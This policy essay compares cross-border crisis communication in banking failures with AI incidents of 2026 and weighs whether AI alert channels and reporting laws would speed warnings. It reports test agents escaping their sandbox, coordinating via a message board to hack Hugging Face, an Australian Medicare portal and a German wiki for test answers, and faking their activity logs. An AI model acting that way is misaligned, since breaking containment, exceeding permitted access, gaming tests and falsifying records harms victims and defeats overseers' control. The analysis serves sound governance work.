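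If Herstatt had closed the night before, the New York bank would have kept its marks and sold them to somebody else. If the mark had fallen 2 percent since the deal, the bank would have lost about $200,000. But because the two payments were a few hours apart, it risked the whole $10 million.

A call from Frankfurt that afternoon would have come too late for banks that had already paid their marks. If the call had come early that morning, the banks that heard the news would have been saved by stopping their payments at once, but Herstatt would then have failed at the expense of the banks that hadn't heard.

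Asking New York about when to close Herstatt would have been more useful. By 10 pm in Frankfurt, New York's banks would have closed too, and Herstatt could have paid out most of the dollars it owed that day, if its account there held enough. Its German creditors might have objected, since those payments would have left less for them. But somebody would at least have weighed the losses abroad before choosing the hour.

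The trouble also spread to banks that had no dealings with Herstatt. Norman (2015), in *BoE archives reveal little known lesson from the 1974 failure of Herstatt*, describes a chain reaction in which banks in different countries delayed the payments they owed one another. Each delay was sensible for the bank that made it, but if A won't pay B until C has paid A, and C is waiting for money from B, all three can get stuck even though they are sound. Fast communication between central banks could have helped more here, because they could have found out which banks were sound and lent to them until payments resumed. Companies might react similarly to a compromised AI agent, cutting off every outside agent until somebody could tell them which ones were safe.

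At the end of 1974, in response to Herstatt's failure, the central bank governors of the Group of Ten rich countries set up what became the Basel Committee, where bank supervisors from different countries meet regularly. In 1975 the committee agreed on how supervisors should divide responsibility for banks' foreign branches.

Payment systems took longer to change. According to Norman, the failure prompted three decades of work on systems that settle payments in real time. The most direct remedy is payment versus payment, in which a system releases each currency only once it has received the other. CLS, a specialised bank owned by the industry, has offered this since 2002. With such a system, the New York bank in the example would have got its marks back regardless of when Herstatt closed or who knew about it.

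A port could similarly give AI agents access that expires after a few minutes unless the agent's owner keeps confirming that the agent is working properly. Access would then end without anyone having to make a phone call. This wouldn't help if the owner hadn't noticed the fault, and a good remedy can take a long time to spread. According to Central Banking, a Bank for International Settlements study found that only around a third of currency transactions fully removed the settlement risk that Herstatt's collapse exposed.

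### Société Générale, January 2008

An arbitrage trader at Société Générale, one of France's largest banks, was supposed to hold two nearly matching portfolios, so that a loss on one would roughly cancel a gain on the other. Instead he made one-way bets on European share indices and hid them behind fictitious trades. By early January 2008 the bets had reached €50 billion, more than the bank's market value, according to CBS News.

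*Rapport au Premier ministre* (2008), by the French finance minister, Christine Lagarde, sets out who learned of this and when. She wrote it in little more than a week, relying mainly on information from the bank and its regulators.

| January 2008 | What happened | Who learned of the bets |
|---|---|---|
| Friday 18 | Managers find a suspicious trade and start checking | The bank's management |
| Sunday 20 | The bank works out the size of the bets | The Banque de France (the central bank) and the AMF (the markets regulator) |
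| Monday 21 | The bank starts selling | Nobody abroad |
| Tuesday 22 | The bank keeps selling; the Federal Reserve cuts interest rates by 0.75 percentage points | Nobody abroad |
| Wednesday 23 | The bank finishes selling | Lagarde at 8 am; later the Federal Reserve, the European Central Bank and other European supervisors |
| Thursday 24 | The bank announces a loss of €4.9 billion | The public |

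The Federal Reserve cut rates a day before the Banque de France told it about the sales. Lagarde's account can't rule out that somebody in Washington had heard a rumour, but her timing is believable because the three-day silence she describes was embarrassing for the French authorities.

The effect of the sales on prices is less clear. By the bank's own figures, its sales never exceeded 8.1 percent of a day's trading in any of the three index futures it was selling. Lagarde accepted that any sale pushes prices down, other things being equal, but concluded that this one had not caused the slide. CBS News reported that others were speculating about the effect.

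The 8.1 percent figure is not very reassuring. In May 2010, the mutual fund company at the centre of the official explanation for the crash had set its program to sell 9 percent of trading volume, though in one afternoon rather than over three days. Lagarde's better evidence was the timing of the falls. The French share index had dropped to its lowest level in more than a year on Friday, before the bank sold anything. On Monday, Tokyo fell 3.9 percent and Hong Kong 5.5 percent, in a slide that began before European markets opened. The bank's sales therefore can't have started the fall in Europe, though they may have deepened it.

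We can only guess whether the Federal Reserve would have cut rates by less, or waited, if it had known about the French sales. Investors were also worried about the American economy and bond insurers, and those worries would have remained. But some of the selling the Fed saw in Europe came from one bank that had to sell, and the Fed had no way to tell which part.

An alert channel would not have solved this by itself, because the Banque de France could have phoned the Federal Reserve at any time. The French authorities kept quiet because they feared a leak. If other traders had learned that a bank had to sell €50 billion of futures, they would have sold first, and every extra 1 percent off the price would have cost Société Générale up to €500 million. Lagarde also thought banks dealing with Société Générale might have lost confidence in it. The regulators were so worried that they kept the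 news from their own finance ministry until Wednesday, according to *French finance ministry releases SG post mortem*.

A government that has found a dangerous flaw in an AI model but not yet repaired it would have similar reasons for silence. But telling the Federal Reserve is very different from telling the market, because central bankers handle secret information every day. A call on Sunday night could have been limited to one or two people.

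A rule agreed in advance might have prompted that call. Lagarde thought the government should have heard sooner, and wanted clearer rules on who informs whom, how quickly and under what secrecy. She suggested adding them to the crisis agreements European countries were then drafting. An AI alert channel needs the same kind of rule, because officials can nearly always find a reason to wait another day during an incident. A common trading halt, however, would have made matters worse for Société Générale, which needed open markets to get rid of its bets.

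The best chance to limit the damage had come two months earlier, in November 2007, when Eurex, the German exchange's clearing house, reportedly asked Société Générale about the trader's strategy. So an institution in another country had noticed something odd, but the bank did not uncover the bets until January. Lagarde listed the bank's handling of that inquiry among the matters for investigators to examine. If an alert about an AI model goes only to the company that made it, a busy or defensive employee can end the matter with a plausible answer.

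### The European flash crash, 2 May 2022

The next failure happened too fast for any regulator to phone another. On the morning of 2 May 2022, a London trader at Citi, an American bank, meant to sell $58 million of European shares. The trader typed the amount into the box for the number of index units instead of the one for their value, which created an order to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies.

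Britain's two main financial regulators fined Citi a total of about £62 million in May 2024. The Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) traces how much of Citi's order got through.

| Stage | Stopped | Still live |
|---|---|---|
| The order as typed | Nothing | $444 billion |
| Blocks in the order-entry system that the trader could not override | $248 billion | $196 billion |
| First checks in the trading system | $7 billion | $189 billion |
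| Suspensions while the orders were running | $163 billion | About $26 billion |
| The trader cancels what is left | About $25 billion | None; Citi has sold $1.4 billion |

Citi sold only 0.3 percent of the mistaken order, though that was still about 24 times what the trader had intended. It sold so little partly because the trading program split the orders into small pieces to spread them over the day.

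The trader entered the order at 8:56 am London time and cancelled it at 9:10. By then Citi had sold shares on exchanges in 13 countries. An index of European shares outside Britain fell just over 4 percent in the first five minutes. Nordic markets fell further, by about 6.5 percent in Denmark, 7 percent in Finland and 8 percent in Sweden, and prices returned to roughly their earlier levels after about seven minutes, according to Nasdaq Stockholm (2024). European markets had about a quarter less trading than usual to absorb the orders because of a public holiday in Britain, according to Bloomberg's *Citi’s Painful Flash Crash Highlights Risks From Algo Trades*.

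### Which halts triggered in 2022

The Stockholm exchange told Bloomberg that it had volatility guards. These halt trading in a share if its price moves too far from the last trade or that day's opening price, and each share has its own threshold. The *TRV Risk Monitor* (2022) from ESMA, the European Union's markets regulator, found that such halts increased only moderately across European exchanges around the time of the crash. So the guards did not prevent Sweden's main index from falling about 8 percent.

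The effect of a market-wide rule with the American 7 percent trigger would have depended on the index used. If each country had used its own index, Stockholm would have halted, Copenhagen would have stayed open, and Helsinki would have been right at the trigger. If they had all used the European index, which fell about 4 percent, none of them would have halted.

An American-style halt also lasts 15 minutes, about twice as long as the whole episode. It might have given the trader time to cancel the order before Citi sold more. But investors would have spent those 15 minutes wondering what bad news they had missed, even though the market was about to recover on its own.

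An alert channel between governments could not have helped either. While prices were falling, even Citi's own staff were asking around the bank and checking newswires to find out what was moving the market. The team that normally watched these orders was short-staffed because of planned leave and had handed over to another desk, which did not act on 284 alerts. A third team emailed a warning, but only 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order, and it did not follow up for four hours. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the PRA, the regulator responsible for banks' safety, says the trader found the mistake without help from either monitoring team.

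A call from the Stockholm exchange to Citi might have helped. The exchange's surveillance staff had spotted the price drop, but the exchange later accused Citi of failing to keep its contact details up to date and to report problems promptly. The exchange's disciplinary committee found five rule breaches and fined Citi 6 million kronor. A regular test call would have revealed that the contact details were out of date.

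The simplest remedy was a limit on the total value of an order. Citi's New York trading desk had used one since 2013, and the PRA says that the same limit in London would have stopped the whole $444 billion. London's order system displayed 711 warnings in one window, with only the first 18 lines visible, and let the trader dismiss most of them at once. The crash therefore supports the case for fixing safeguards inside companies rather than building international mechanisms. But it also shows that a company can have a good safeguard in one country and fail to install it in another, so foreign regulators have a reason to check for such gaps.

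European regulators have since worked on both trading halts and pre-trade checks. A month after the crash, ESMA's chair, Verena Ross, said that a discussion of how exchanges design circuit breakers might be warranted (Euronews, 2022). In October 2023, ESMA issued guidance to supervisors on calibrating circuit breakers, after finding that exchanges' settings differed significantly even for the same securities (Regulation Tomorrow, 2023). In January 2024, ESMA and national regulators began a joint review of the checks that trading firms make before they send an order (ESMA, 2024).

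### Credit Suisse, March 2023

Credit Suisse was a Swiss bank large enough for its failure to threaten the world's financial system. After the 2008 crisis, governments agreed that every such bank should have a crisis management group, in which its home regulator and its most important foreign regulators plan for its failure. The members agree in advance who will do what and which information they will share. These groups are the closest equivalent in finance to the standing arrangement that supporters of an AI coordinator have in mind.

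The plan for Credit Suisse relied on a bail-in, which makes investors rather than taxpayers pay for a bank's losses. The Swiss regulator, FINMA, would wipe out the shareholders and convert bonds worth more than 50 billion Swiss francs into new shares, making the bondholders the owners. FINMA would do this once, at the top of the group, and foreign authorities would recognise the decision without closing the bank's local offices. A shutdown protocol for AI could work similarly, with the developer's home country giving one order and other countries agreeing beforehand to follow it.

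The Financial Stability Board's review, *2023 Bank Failures* (2023), describes what the group did once the bank was in trouble. FINMA stepped up its meetings from the summer of 2022. In early October, clients and other banks were withdrawing up to 15 billion francs a day. The Securities and Exchange Commission was invited to join the group in November, but joining took some time because its commissioners had to approve the terms. FINMA valued the bank twice, went through English translations of its draft orders with the other members, and agreed a timetable with them. It had expected to need seven to ten days to carry out the plan, but reduced that to five.

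In March, three American banks failed and investors became nervous about others. Credit Suisse's clients began another run on Wednesday 15 March. On Saturday morning the group's members received near-final documents, and by Sunday FINMA was ready to act. Under the plan, the bank would have reopened on Monday with new managers and far more capital than it needed. The foreign authorities told the FSB that they had been ready to support the plan and confident it could work.

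The contacts therefore mostly worked as their designers had hoped. Foreign regulators followed the bank's decline for months, and no surprise in London or New York blocked the plan. Société Générale's regulators had told nobody abroad for three days because they thought secrecy required it. The Credit Suisse group's experience suggests that officials in different countries can share information that is even more dangerous if they have already agreed who receives it and on what terms.

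### Why Switzerland did not use the plan

That Sunday, the Swiss authorities instead arranged for its rival UBS to take over Credit Suisse. They doubted that a bail-in would restore confidence, because customers might keep leaving even a well-capitalized bank if they doubted its future. They also feared that imposing losses on so many bondholders, days after the American failures, could cause trouble elsewhere. A merger offered certainty before markets opened on Monday.

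Karin Keller-Sutter, the Swiss finance minister, did not want her country to experiment by being the first to close a global bank, according to BusinessLIVE's *Switzerland was right to back Credit Suisse rescue plan, report notes* (2023). A minister deciding whether to be the first to shut down a widely used AI model would probably be reluctant too.

The FSB cites a report by a group of experts on banking stability, which found that most interviewees, including representatives of foreign authorities, thought the risk of a global financial crisis considerably less serious than Swiss officials did. Thirteen large investors told the FSB's reviewers that the market had generally expected a bail-in. But these people were speaking after the crisis had passed, and they would not have had to take the blame if the plan had failed.

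The FSB, which wrote the framework, concluded that it was sound because the Swiss had a workable alternative to the merger. That verdict is generous. FINMA was ready to carry out a bail-in, but nobody knows whether it would have worked, and there was at least one serious legal doubt. American investors held many of the bonds, and American law treats turning bonds into shares as a sale of securities, which the bank must register or show to be exempt. The Commission does not confirm exemptions in advance, so Credit Suisse would have had to rely on its lawyers' opinion. The Commission's staff also thought that a bank would struggle to prepare the necessary disclosures in a weekend. The group had found the problem and prepared an answer, but only a court could have settled the question.

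Much of the preparation was useful anyway. Swiss officials had already drafted a law letting the central bank make government-guaranteed loans to a failing bank. They put it into force by emergency decree that weekend, and it supported the merger. The bail-in plan probably also helped in the negotiations, because Credit Suisse's shareholders would have lost everything under it, whereas the merger gave them 3 billion francs of UBS shares.

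The main weakness was that years of work had produced only one plan. The group had never prepared to transfer the whole bank to a buyer under FINMA's emergency powers, because the bank was so large and complicated. The Swiss instead chose a merger, and the government promised to cover up to 9 billion francs of UBS's losses. Taxpayers carried that risk until UBS ended the guarantee in August 2023. The FSB now wants authorities to prepare several options and to practise making decisions as well as carrying them out. An AI exercise that tested only whether engineers could switch off a model would miss the harder task of getting a minister to choose between a shutdown and an untested last-minute offer.

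Five days of preparation would also be too long for many emergencies. Silicon Valley Bank, one of the American banks that failed that month, announced losses on 8 March. By the end of the next day, customers had withdrawn more than $40 billion and were about to withdraw another $100 billion. The bank's regulators had little planning to work from. Credit Suisse's regulators had time for a slower process because the first run, in October, had given them five months' notice.

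The arrangement worked less well for countries outside the group. The merger wiped out about 16 billion francs of a risky kind of Credit Suisse bond, while shareholders, who would normally lose everything first, kept something. Investors elsewhere began to worry about similar bonds from other banks, and authorities in Britain, Hong Kong and the European Union had to issue statements to reassure them. FINMA had spoken to regulators in Asia, where markets open first, but the FSB thought it might be desirable to contact more countries, including those a failure would affect only indirectly. An AI response group limited to countries where the big developers have offices would leave out far more of the people affected, because a popular model has users almost everywhere.

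## Who was told, and who acted, in the AI incidents of 2026

In most of the financial cases, officials close to the problem learned of it early and had to decide whom to call abroad. In the AI incidents of 2026, companies often had the key facts first, and governments learned what the companies chose or were required to tell them. If companies already inform governments quickly, a new alert channel would add little.

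Two of these incidents are useful to compare because both began when OpenAI's agents, during internal work, accessed systems without permission. The victims were Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the Australian government. The Medicare dates are in Australian time.

| Stage | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 11 July: agents break into the company's servers | 19 June: an agent breaks into the portal |
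| Detection | Hugging Face by 16 July; OpenAI on 19 July | OpenAI by 12 August |
| Containment | Hugging Face by 16 July; OpenAI starts stopping the tests on 19 July | Australian staff are working on repairs by 14 September |
| Notice to the victim | By 21 July | 10 September; staff read it on 11 September |
| Notice to governments | Hugging Face tells law enforcement by 16 July; OpenAI tells the EU by 18 September | Cyber-intelligence agency on 15 September; prime minister's office on 19 September |
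| Publication | Hugging Face on 16 July; OpenAI on 21 July | Prime minister on 24 September |

### Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, with fewer safeguards than its products have. It had tried to keep the agents off the internet, but they got online and looked for the test's answers on other companies' systems. About 1,200 agents found a place to leave one another messages, and 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

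The first chance to prevent the Hugging Face breach came about six weeks earlier. In late May, one of OpenAI's teams saw agents exchanging messages on a message board and getting onto the internet, according to the company's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). But the leaders who dealt with a security incident on 5 July didn't know about the board or see why it mattered. Their staff repaired the damage, and the tests resumed. An alert in June hadn't stopped the tests either, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. Governments could not have passed on a warning that hadn't reached the right people inside OpenAI.

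Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced on 16 July that it had contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent and reported it to law enforcement. It did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's security staff got their own alert on 19 July, connected the two events the next day, and announced the company's involvement on 21 July. Hugging Face could block the agents from its servers, but only OpenAI could shut them down, and they kept pushing further into OpenAI's own network until 19 July.

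For several days, Hugging Face had traces of an attack and OpenAI had the records that explained it, but nobody had compared the two. After Hugging Face's report, investigators could have asked each large AI company whether its test machines had contacted those servers at those times. OpenAI took about a day to find the connection once it started looking, so if someone had asked on 16 July, it might have found the answer by the 17th, two days before its own alert. The FBI can ask when both companies are American, but if the victim were in Tokyo, Japanese police would need somebody in Washington to ask American companies that night.

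KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* includes a thought experiment relevant to the case for hotlines. KQED asked Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, to imagine that a foreign state had deliberately done what OpenAI's models did. He expected Americans to call it a dangerous act of cyber-espionage and eventually respond with an indictment or sanctions.

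If the servers had belonged to a Chinese company, the planned US-China channel would have carried no information about the attack for the first nine days, because even OpenAI could not have explained it until 20 July.

After OpenAI came forward, American officials mostly sought information. California's attorney general announced an investigation. Alabama's attorney general sent the company a subpoena in late August, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

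### The Medicare portal

The Australian case is a better test of international warning, because an American company's agent had broken into a foreign government's system. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. It got into a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance, and retrieved some non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records or kept any access.

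Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament. (Other accounts date the breach to 18 June, which it still was in California.) The news took 92 days to reach the prime minister's office:

- up to 54 days before OpenAI's security team recorded the breach, during a review of billions of test and training runs
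- at least 29 days more before OpenAI emailed Services Australia
- 9 days to get from the agency's inbox to the prime minister's office

A hotline between the US and Australian governments would not by itself have shortened any of these delays, because the two are close allies that can already talk whenever they like, and no federal law clearly required OpenAI to tell the US government.

OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation and give the agencies a detailed account, but accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). The wait mattered because the vulnerability was still there, and for about a month OpenAI's staff knew of a way into a government system that the government hadn't found but criminals might have. Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, said that OpenAI's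 chief executive, Sam Altman, had not mentioned the breach when they met earlier in September. Altman may not have known about it.

The email went to an address for public reports of security flaws. It arrived at 2:42 am on 10 September, and nobody noticed it until a daily check the following afternoon, although the agency has a 24-hour security centre. Staff began testing the claim only after the weekend, confirmed it on 15 September and told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber-intelligence agency. OpenAI had offered a briefing and supporting evidence, but Services Australia did not contact the company for details until 22 September.

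A named contact on each side would have saved several of those days. So would the rule suggested earlier for alert channels, that a sender who gets no confirmation within minutes contacts someone else. Neither measure requires a treaty or the involvement of a second government.

OpenAI apologised after the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made the breach public. It promised money for cyber defences and a local response task force, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026) reports. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* covers the reporting duties of AI companies, escalation within government and information sharing between agencies. Australia plans to introduce an AI safety law in 2027.

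### What companies must report, and to whom

Companies already have legal duties to report some AI incidents. For coordination, the last column of this table matters most.

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Can the recipient tell other countries? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious harm involving an AI product in a high-risk use, such as medical care | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for most others | Authority in the EU country where it happened | Must tell the European Commission at once; may tell regulators outside the EU under a confidentiality agreement |
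| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Serious incident involving one of the most powerful general-purpose models | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for serious cybersecurity breaches, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | May, under a confidentiality agreement |
| California, SB 53 | Death, injury or catastrophe, or a model that deceives its developer and so raises catastrophic risk | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | State Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour cases, a suitable authority | May tell the US federal government; no mention of foreign ones |
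| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Same definition as California | 72 hours | New York State | No duty to |

Illinois will also have a 72-hour rule from January 2027, with essentially the same definition, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA).

Nothing in the table would have required anyone to tell Australia. If New York's rule had been in force and had covered the Medicare breach, OpenAI would have had to report it to New York officials by about 15 August, nearly four weeks before its email. California's law, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, lets the state pass reports to its legislature, its governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but officials must first consider trade secrets and national security. For Australian officials to learn of the breach from a state report, the state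 would have had to pass it to Washington, and Washington to Canberra.

The 24-hour rule, however, might allow notice to a foreign authority. It calls for notice to an authority "with jurisdiction" that suits the incident, and does not require that authority to be American. If an agent was endangering patients in a Sydney hospital, a company could reasonably read the rule as a reason to phone the Australian police. I doubt California's legislators had this in mind, but they could easily make it explicit.

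All of these deadlines also start when the company learns of the incident, so they would not have applied during the first 54 days in the Medicare case. A shorter deadline can even give a company a reason to look less hard for incidents.

The laws already address OpenAI's reason for waiting. California lets a developer amend its first report, and the EU accepts an incomplete first report followed by a full one. A company can therefore send a few lines on the first day without claiming to know what happened.

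### Why California did not get a report

Jonathan Snow, of California's Office of Emergency Services, told a state hearing on 10 August that the Hugging Face breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, had tentatively reached the same conclusion in July. Since the breach caused no injury or catastrophic damage, only the law's category for deceptive models could apply. That category requires that a model deceive its developer to get around controls or monitoring, that it do so outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour, and that the deception show a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

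KQED reported that the law excluded the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena's reading seems better to me. They say OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, not to see whether agents would deceive it and attack a real company. In July, they were unsure whether the agents had deceived anyone. The independent investigation, published on 26 August, found that some agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which strengthens the case that they had. The remaining question is the risk of a catastrophe, and OpenAI itself called the breach a "warning shot" for the world.

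So the breach came closer to the threshold than Snow's remark suggests, but the state did not change its view. In September, a spokesperson for the office told Mission Local that the law was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That is reasonable, but an attack by 700 agents on another company was not a routine incident.

Arnold and Llerena object that the law makes a company determine whether an incident involved deception or greater risk before it knows whether to report, even though officials need the report to determine this themselves. Gomez and colleagues object similarly to laws that wait for confirmed harm.

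### Why Europe did

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that OpenAI notified the EU about the Hugging Face incident. According to Fischer and Presta, the AI Office found the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation.

OpenAI may not have had to report the breach. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident covers death and injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The breach arguably caused none of these. The Commission has said that serious cybersecurity breaches count, but its guidance isn't binding. The duty to report also begins only when a company puts a model on the market, and OpenAI never released the model that did most of the damage, as The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out. But agents using GPT-5.6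 Sol, which was not confined to internal research, had repeated part of the attack and copied private data. That would give the AI Office an argument that it has jurisdiction.

The "German wiki" in that title was a dormant website about programming. Starting in May, OpenAI's agents made about 17,000 edits to it, partly to share answers to their tasks. This was a second case of an American company's agents misusing a foreign system, and again it did not come to light through any official channel. Outside researchers found the activity, and Reuters linked it to OpenAI.

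Still, Europe did better than California. Its regulator got a report, judged it inadequate and could ask for more information. That power may matter more than a short deadline, because a company can meet a deadline with a report that contains very little. On California's form, a company has to give only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model.

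### A common form

Incident reports are easier to share between countries if they follow a common format. The OECD published a common reporting framework for AI incidents in February 2025. Its 29 criteria cover details such as what happened, who was harmed, how severe the harm was and what kind of AI system was involved. Countries can adopt these criteria and keep their own laws on who must report.

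In the Medicare case, a form of this kind might have helped the staff who opened OpenAI's email recognize that it was not an ordinary tip from the public. But while the framework makes existing reports easier to compare, it sets no deadline for reporting and includes no process for sending reports to anyone.

The OECD's separate incident monitor takes its information from the news instead. *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026), an AI-generated entry that does not represent the OECD's official view, is dated 28 July, a week after OpenAI's announcement. It lists the AI system involved as ChatGPT, which would lead an official looking for the fault to a consumer product instead of an internal research model. At first, only the developer could have filled in that field correctly.

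### The case for voluntary disclosure

In some ways, the companies did better than the laws in these incidents. OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face breach the day after discovering it. California's deadline, had it applied, would have allowed another two weeks. The company then published a long technical account and let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, conduct their own investigation. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the company did this because it believes it should share what it learns with the wider community as AI reaches new levels of ability. Anthropic has also published a detailed report on incidents involving its own models.

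Public disclosure has the advantage of reaching every country at the same time. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* explains that California's reports are confidential, and the law exempts them from public records requests. If a developer publishes a plain account, governments in Canberra and Nairobi can read it without another government forwarding it. Arnold and Llerena add that badly designed reporting duties can backfire. If a company has to report only what its risk assessments find, it has a reason to do fewer of them.

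But the same company that took one day over Hugging Face took at least 29 days over Medicare. According to Fischer and Presta, Google waited nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when The Wall Street Journal asked. A company can also limit what outsiders examine. METR and Redwood could study only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had seen odd behaviour in May. They also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI had investigated and fixed the problem.

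Governments can't learn much from a company's silence when reporting is voluntary. In July, KQED noted that only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed such escapes, but cautioned that this didn't prove other companies had none. Cases at Meta and Google have since come out. Companies that disclose incidents attract investigations and subpoenas, which rewards those that stay silent. OpenAI's leaders have now called for California to strengthen its law, which would benefit them because their competitors would also have to report.

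### Which changes would have saved time

In September GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, made seven recommendations that bear on different parts of the delay. Two would require companies to also report near misses and incidents during training, testing and internal use. That would have removed most of the argument about whether the Hugging Face incident had to be reported, and would probably have covered the Medicare incident too. A third is to develop more reliable ways of tracing an agent to whoever runs it, which could have eliminated the delay between 16 and 20 July.

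GovAI also wants to test safe harbours, which give some legal protection to a company that reports early and candidly. A safe harbour might have shortened OpenAI's month of silence over Medicare if the company stayed silent partly because it feared the consequences. OpenAI says it was waiting for complete information, and permission to send a rough first notice would help more with that than a safe harbour would.

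The other three recommendations concern what happens after an incident. Companies would have to preserve specified data. Independent investigators would examine serious incidents and near misses. Developers would have to plan repairs, show that they had made them, and share the lessons across the industry. These measures could prevent later incidents, but they wouldn't speed up a warning about one already under way. None of the seven headline recommendations would require a regulator to tell a foreign government anything.

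Arnold and Llerena think the United States and its close allies should share selected information, and point out that the AI Act allows the EU to do so once the two sides have a confidentiality agreement. Fischer and Presta emphasize the gap within the United States, where companies decide how, when and what to report and no federal law clearly covers an AI agent's escape. For a warning to reach a country like Australia, companies would need a duty to report to the US government, and the US government would need an agreement to share that information with other governments.

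Faster messages can still mislead. *The Crowd in the Machine* (Simon, 2026) examines the Hugging Face and German wiki cases using crisis informatics, the study of how people communicate in disasters. People who lose their usual means of communication tend to gather on whatever still works, and the agents did something similar. Simon's main caution is that coordinating well, acting on true beliefs and staying within one's authority do not always go together. The agents divided up work, and some signed their messages cryptographically to prove who had sent them, but they spent days working under the false assumption that the test would check how they had found their answers.

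An official watching such an attack might wrongly take good coordination as evidence of a human plan. Officials on an alert channel could also make the agents' mistake. A cryptographic signature proves that a warning came from Washington, not that it is correct. According to Simon's summary of disaster research, crowds often correct false rumours when they can check them, but the rumours spread when they can't and no authority corrects them. That is another reason to put checkable details in an alert, and a reason to send corrections through the same channel.

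### Grok

Governments didn't need a warning about Grok's sexualised images of real people, some of them children, which began appearing in December 2025. Major governments responded within days but in different ways, as Just Security's *Grok Showed the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like* describes.

Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok. Britain's communications regulator opened an investigation, and France widened an existing one and raided the Paris offices of X, the social network where Grok is available. India demanded compliance reports. Brazil's chief prosecutor gave X five days to stop the images or face legal action. The European Commission ordered X to preserve its documents. California's attorney general sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter, while US senators could only ask Apple and Google to remove X from their app stores.

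The company then stopped Grok from making sexualised deepfakes in places where they were illegal, but users elsewhere could still make them.

The uneven national restrictions on Grok resemble the mismatched trading halts of 1987 and 2015, but the harm spread more directly. When one market halts, sellers have to move to another before they can do any damage there, whereas Grok's users could harm people in other countries without moving. Suppose a man in a country with no restriction makes an image of a woman in Jakarta and posts it. Indonesia's block keeps Indonesians from using the tool, at least without a VPN, but it doesn't stop him. A country that restricts the tool protects other countries' residents from its own users, but gives its own residents much less protection.

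There is also no good evidence that blocking Grok in some countries made things worse in others, as halting one market sometimes does. People in Indonesia may have used VPNs or other tools to get around the block, but Just Security's account does not show a rise in images from countries that left Grok running. The case therefore supports the claim that partial stops leave gaps, but provides little evidence on whether they push harm into neighbouring countries.

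Just Security calls this an easy case, because sexual images of children are not protected speech anywhere, but argues that the response still failed. It proposes a rapid response network of national AI safety institutes, including China's counterpart, whose members would have to share incident data within 24 to 48 hours. Governments would also sign notification agreements with one another.

Faster data would have made little difference in the Grok case, because the images were already public. The proposal also suggests, less prominently, that the notification agreements could set a minimum response that every government promises to make, however strict or lax its own laws. This idea is more promising, though Just Security does not specify the response. For images of children, it might be an order to disable the function for all users within a day or two, which would matter most coming from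 the United States, where xAI has its headquarters. American free-speech law would make it much harder for the United States to promise something similar for images of adults.

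## Do rival governments use alert channels when it matters?

An alert channel depends on a government sending an embarrassing warning quickly, and on the other side answering and believing it. No AI channel has a record yet, but governments have spent sixty years setting up lines for nuclear crises, reactor accidents, epidemics and cybercrime. On the whole, they have answered test calls reliably but admitted accidents only after somebody abroad had noticed.

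### The Moscow-Washington hotline in 1967

In the early 1960s, the Soviet embassy in Washington gave its telegrams to a messenger. Lawfare recounts that the ambassador could only pray the messenger wouldn't stop to chat with a girl on the way to the telegraph office. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 convinced both governments that they needed a faster way to communicate, and the hotline between them opened on 30 August 1963.

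The Cold War hotline used teletype machines that printed messages on each side, rather than a red telephone, because a live conversation risked mistranslation and lost tempers, according to VOA. Technicians still exchange test messages every hour, according to *Was there really a red telephone hotline during the Cold War*.

Moscow and Washington first made real use of their hotline during the Six-Day War between Israel and its Arab neighbours, as Simon and Simon (2017) describe in *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War*. The crisis began on 12 May 1967, when Moscow gave Egypt false information that Israeli troops were massing on the Syrian border. Neither government used the line for more than three weeks as war approached. The Soviet premier, Aleksey Kosygin, sent his first message on 5 June, about six hours after the fighting started. He and President Johnson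 had exchanged 20 messages by 10 June, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*.

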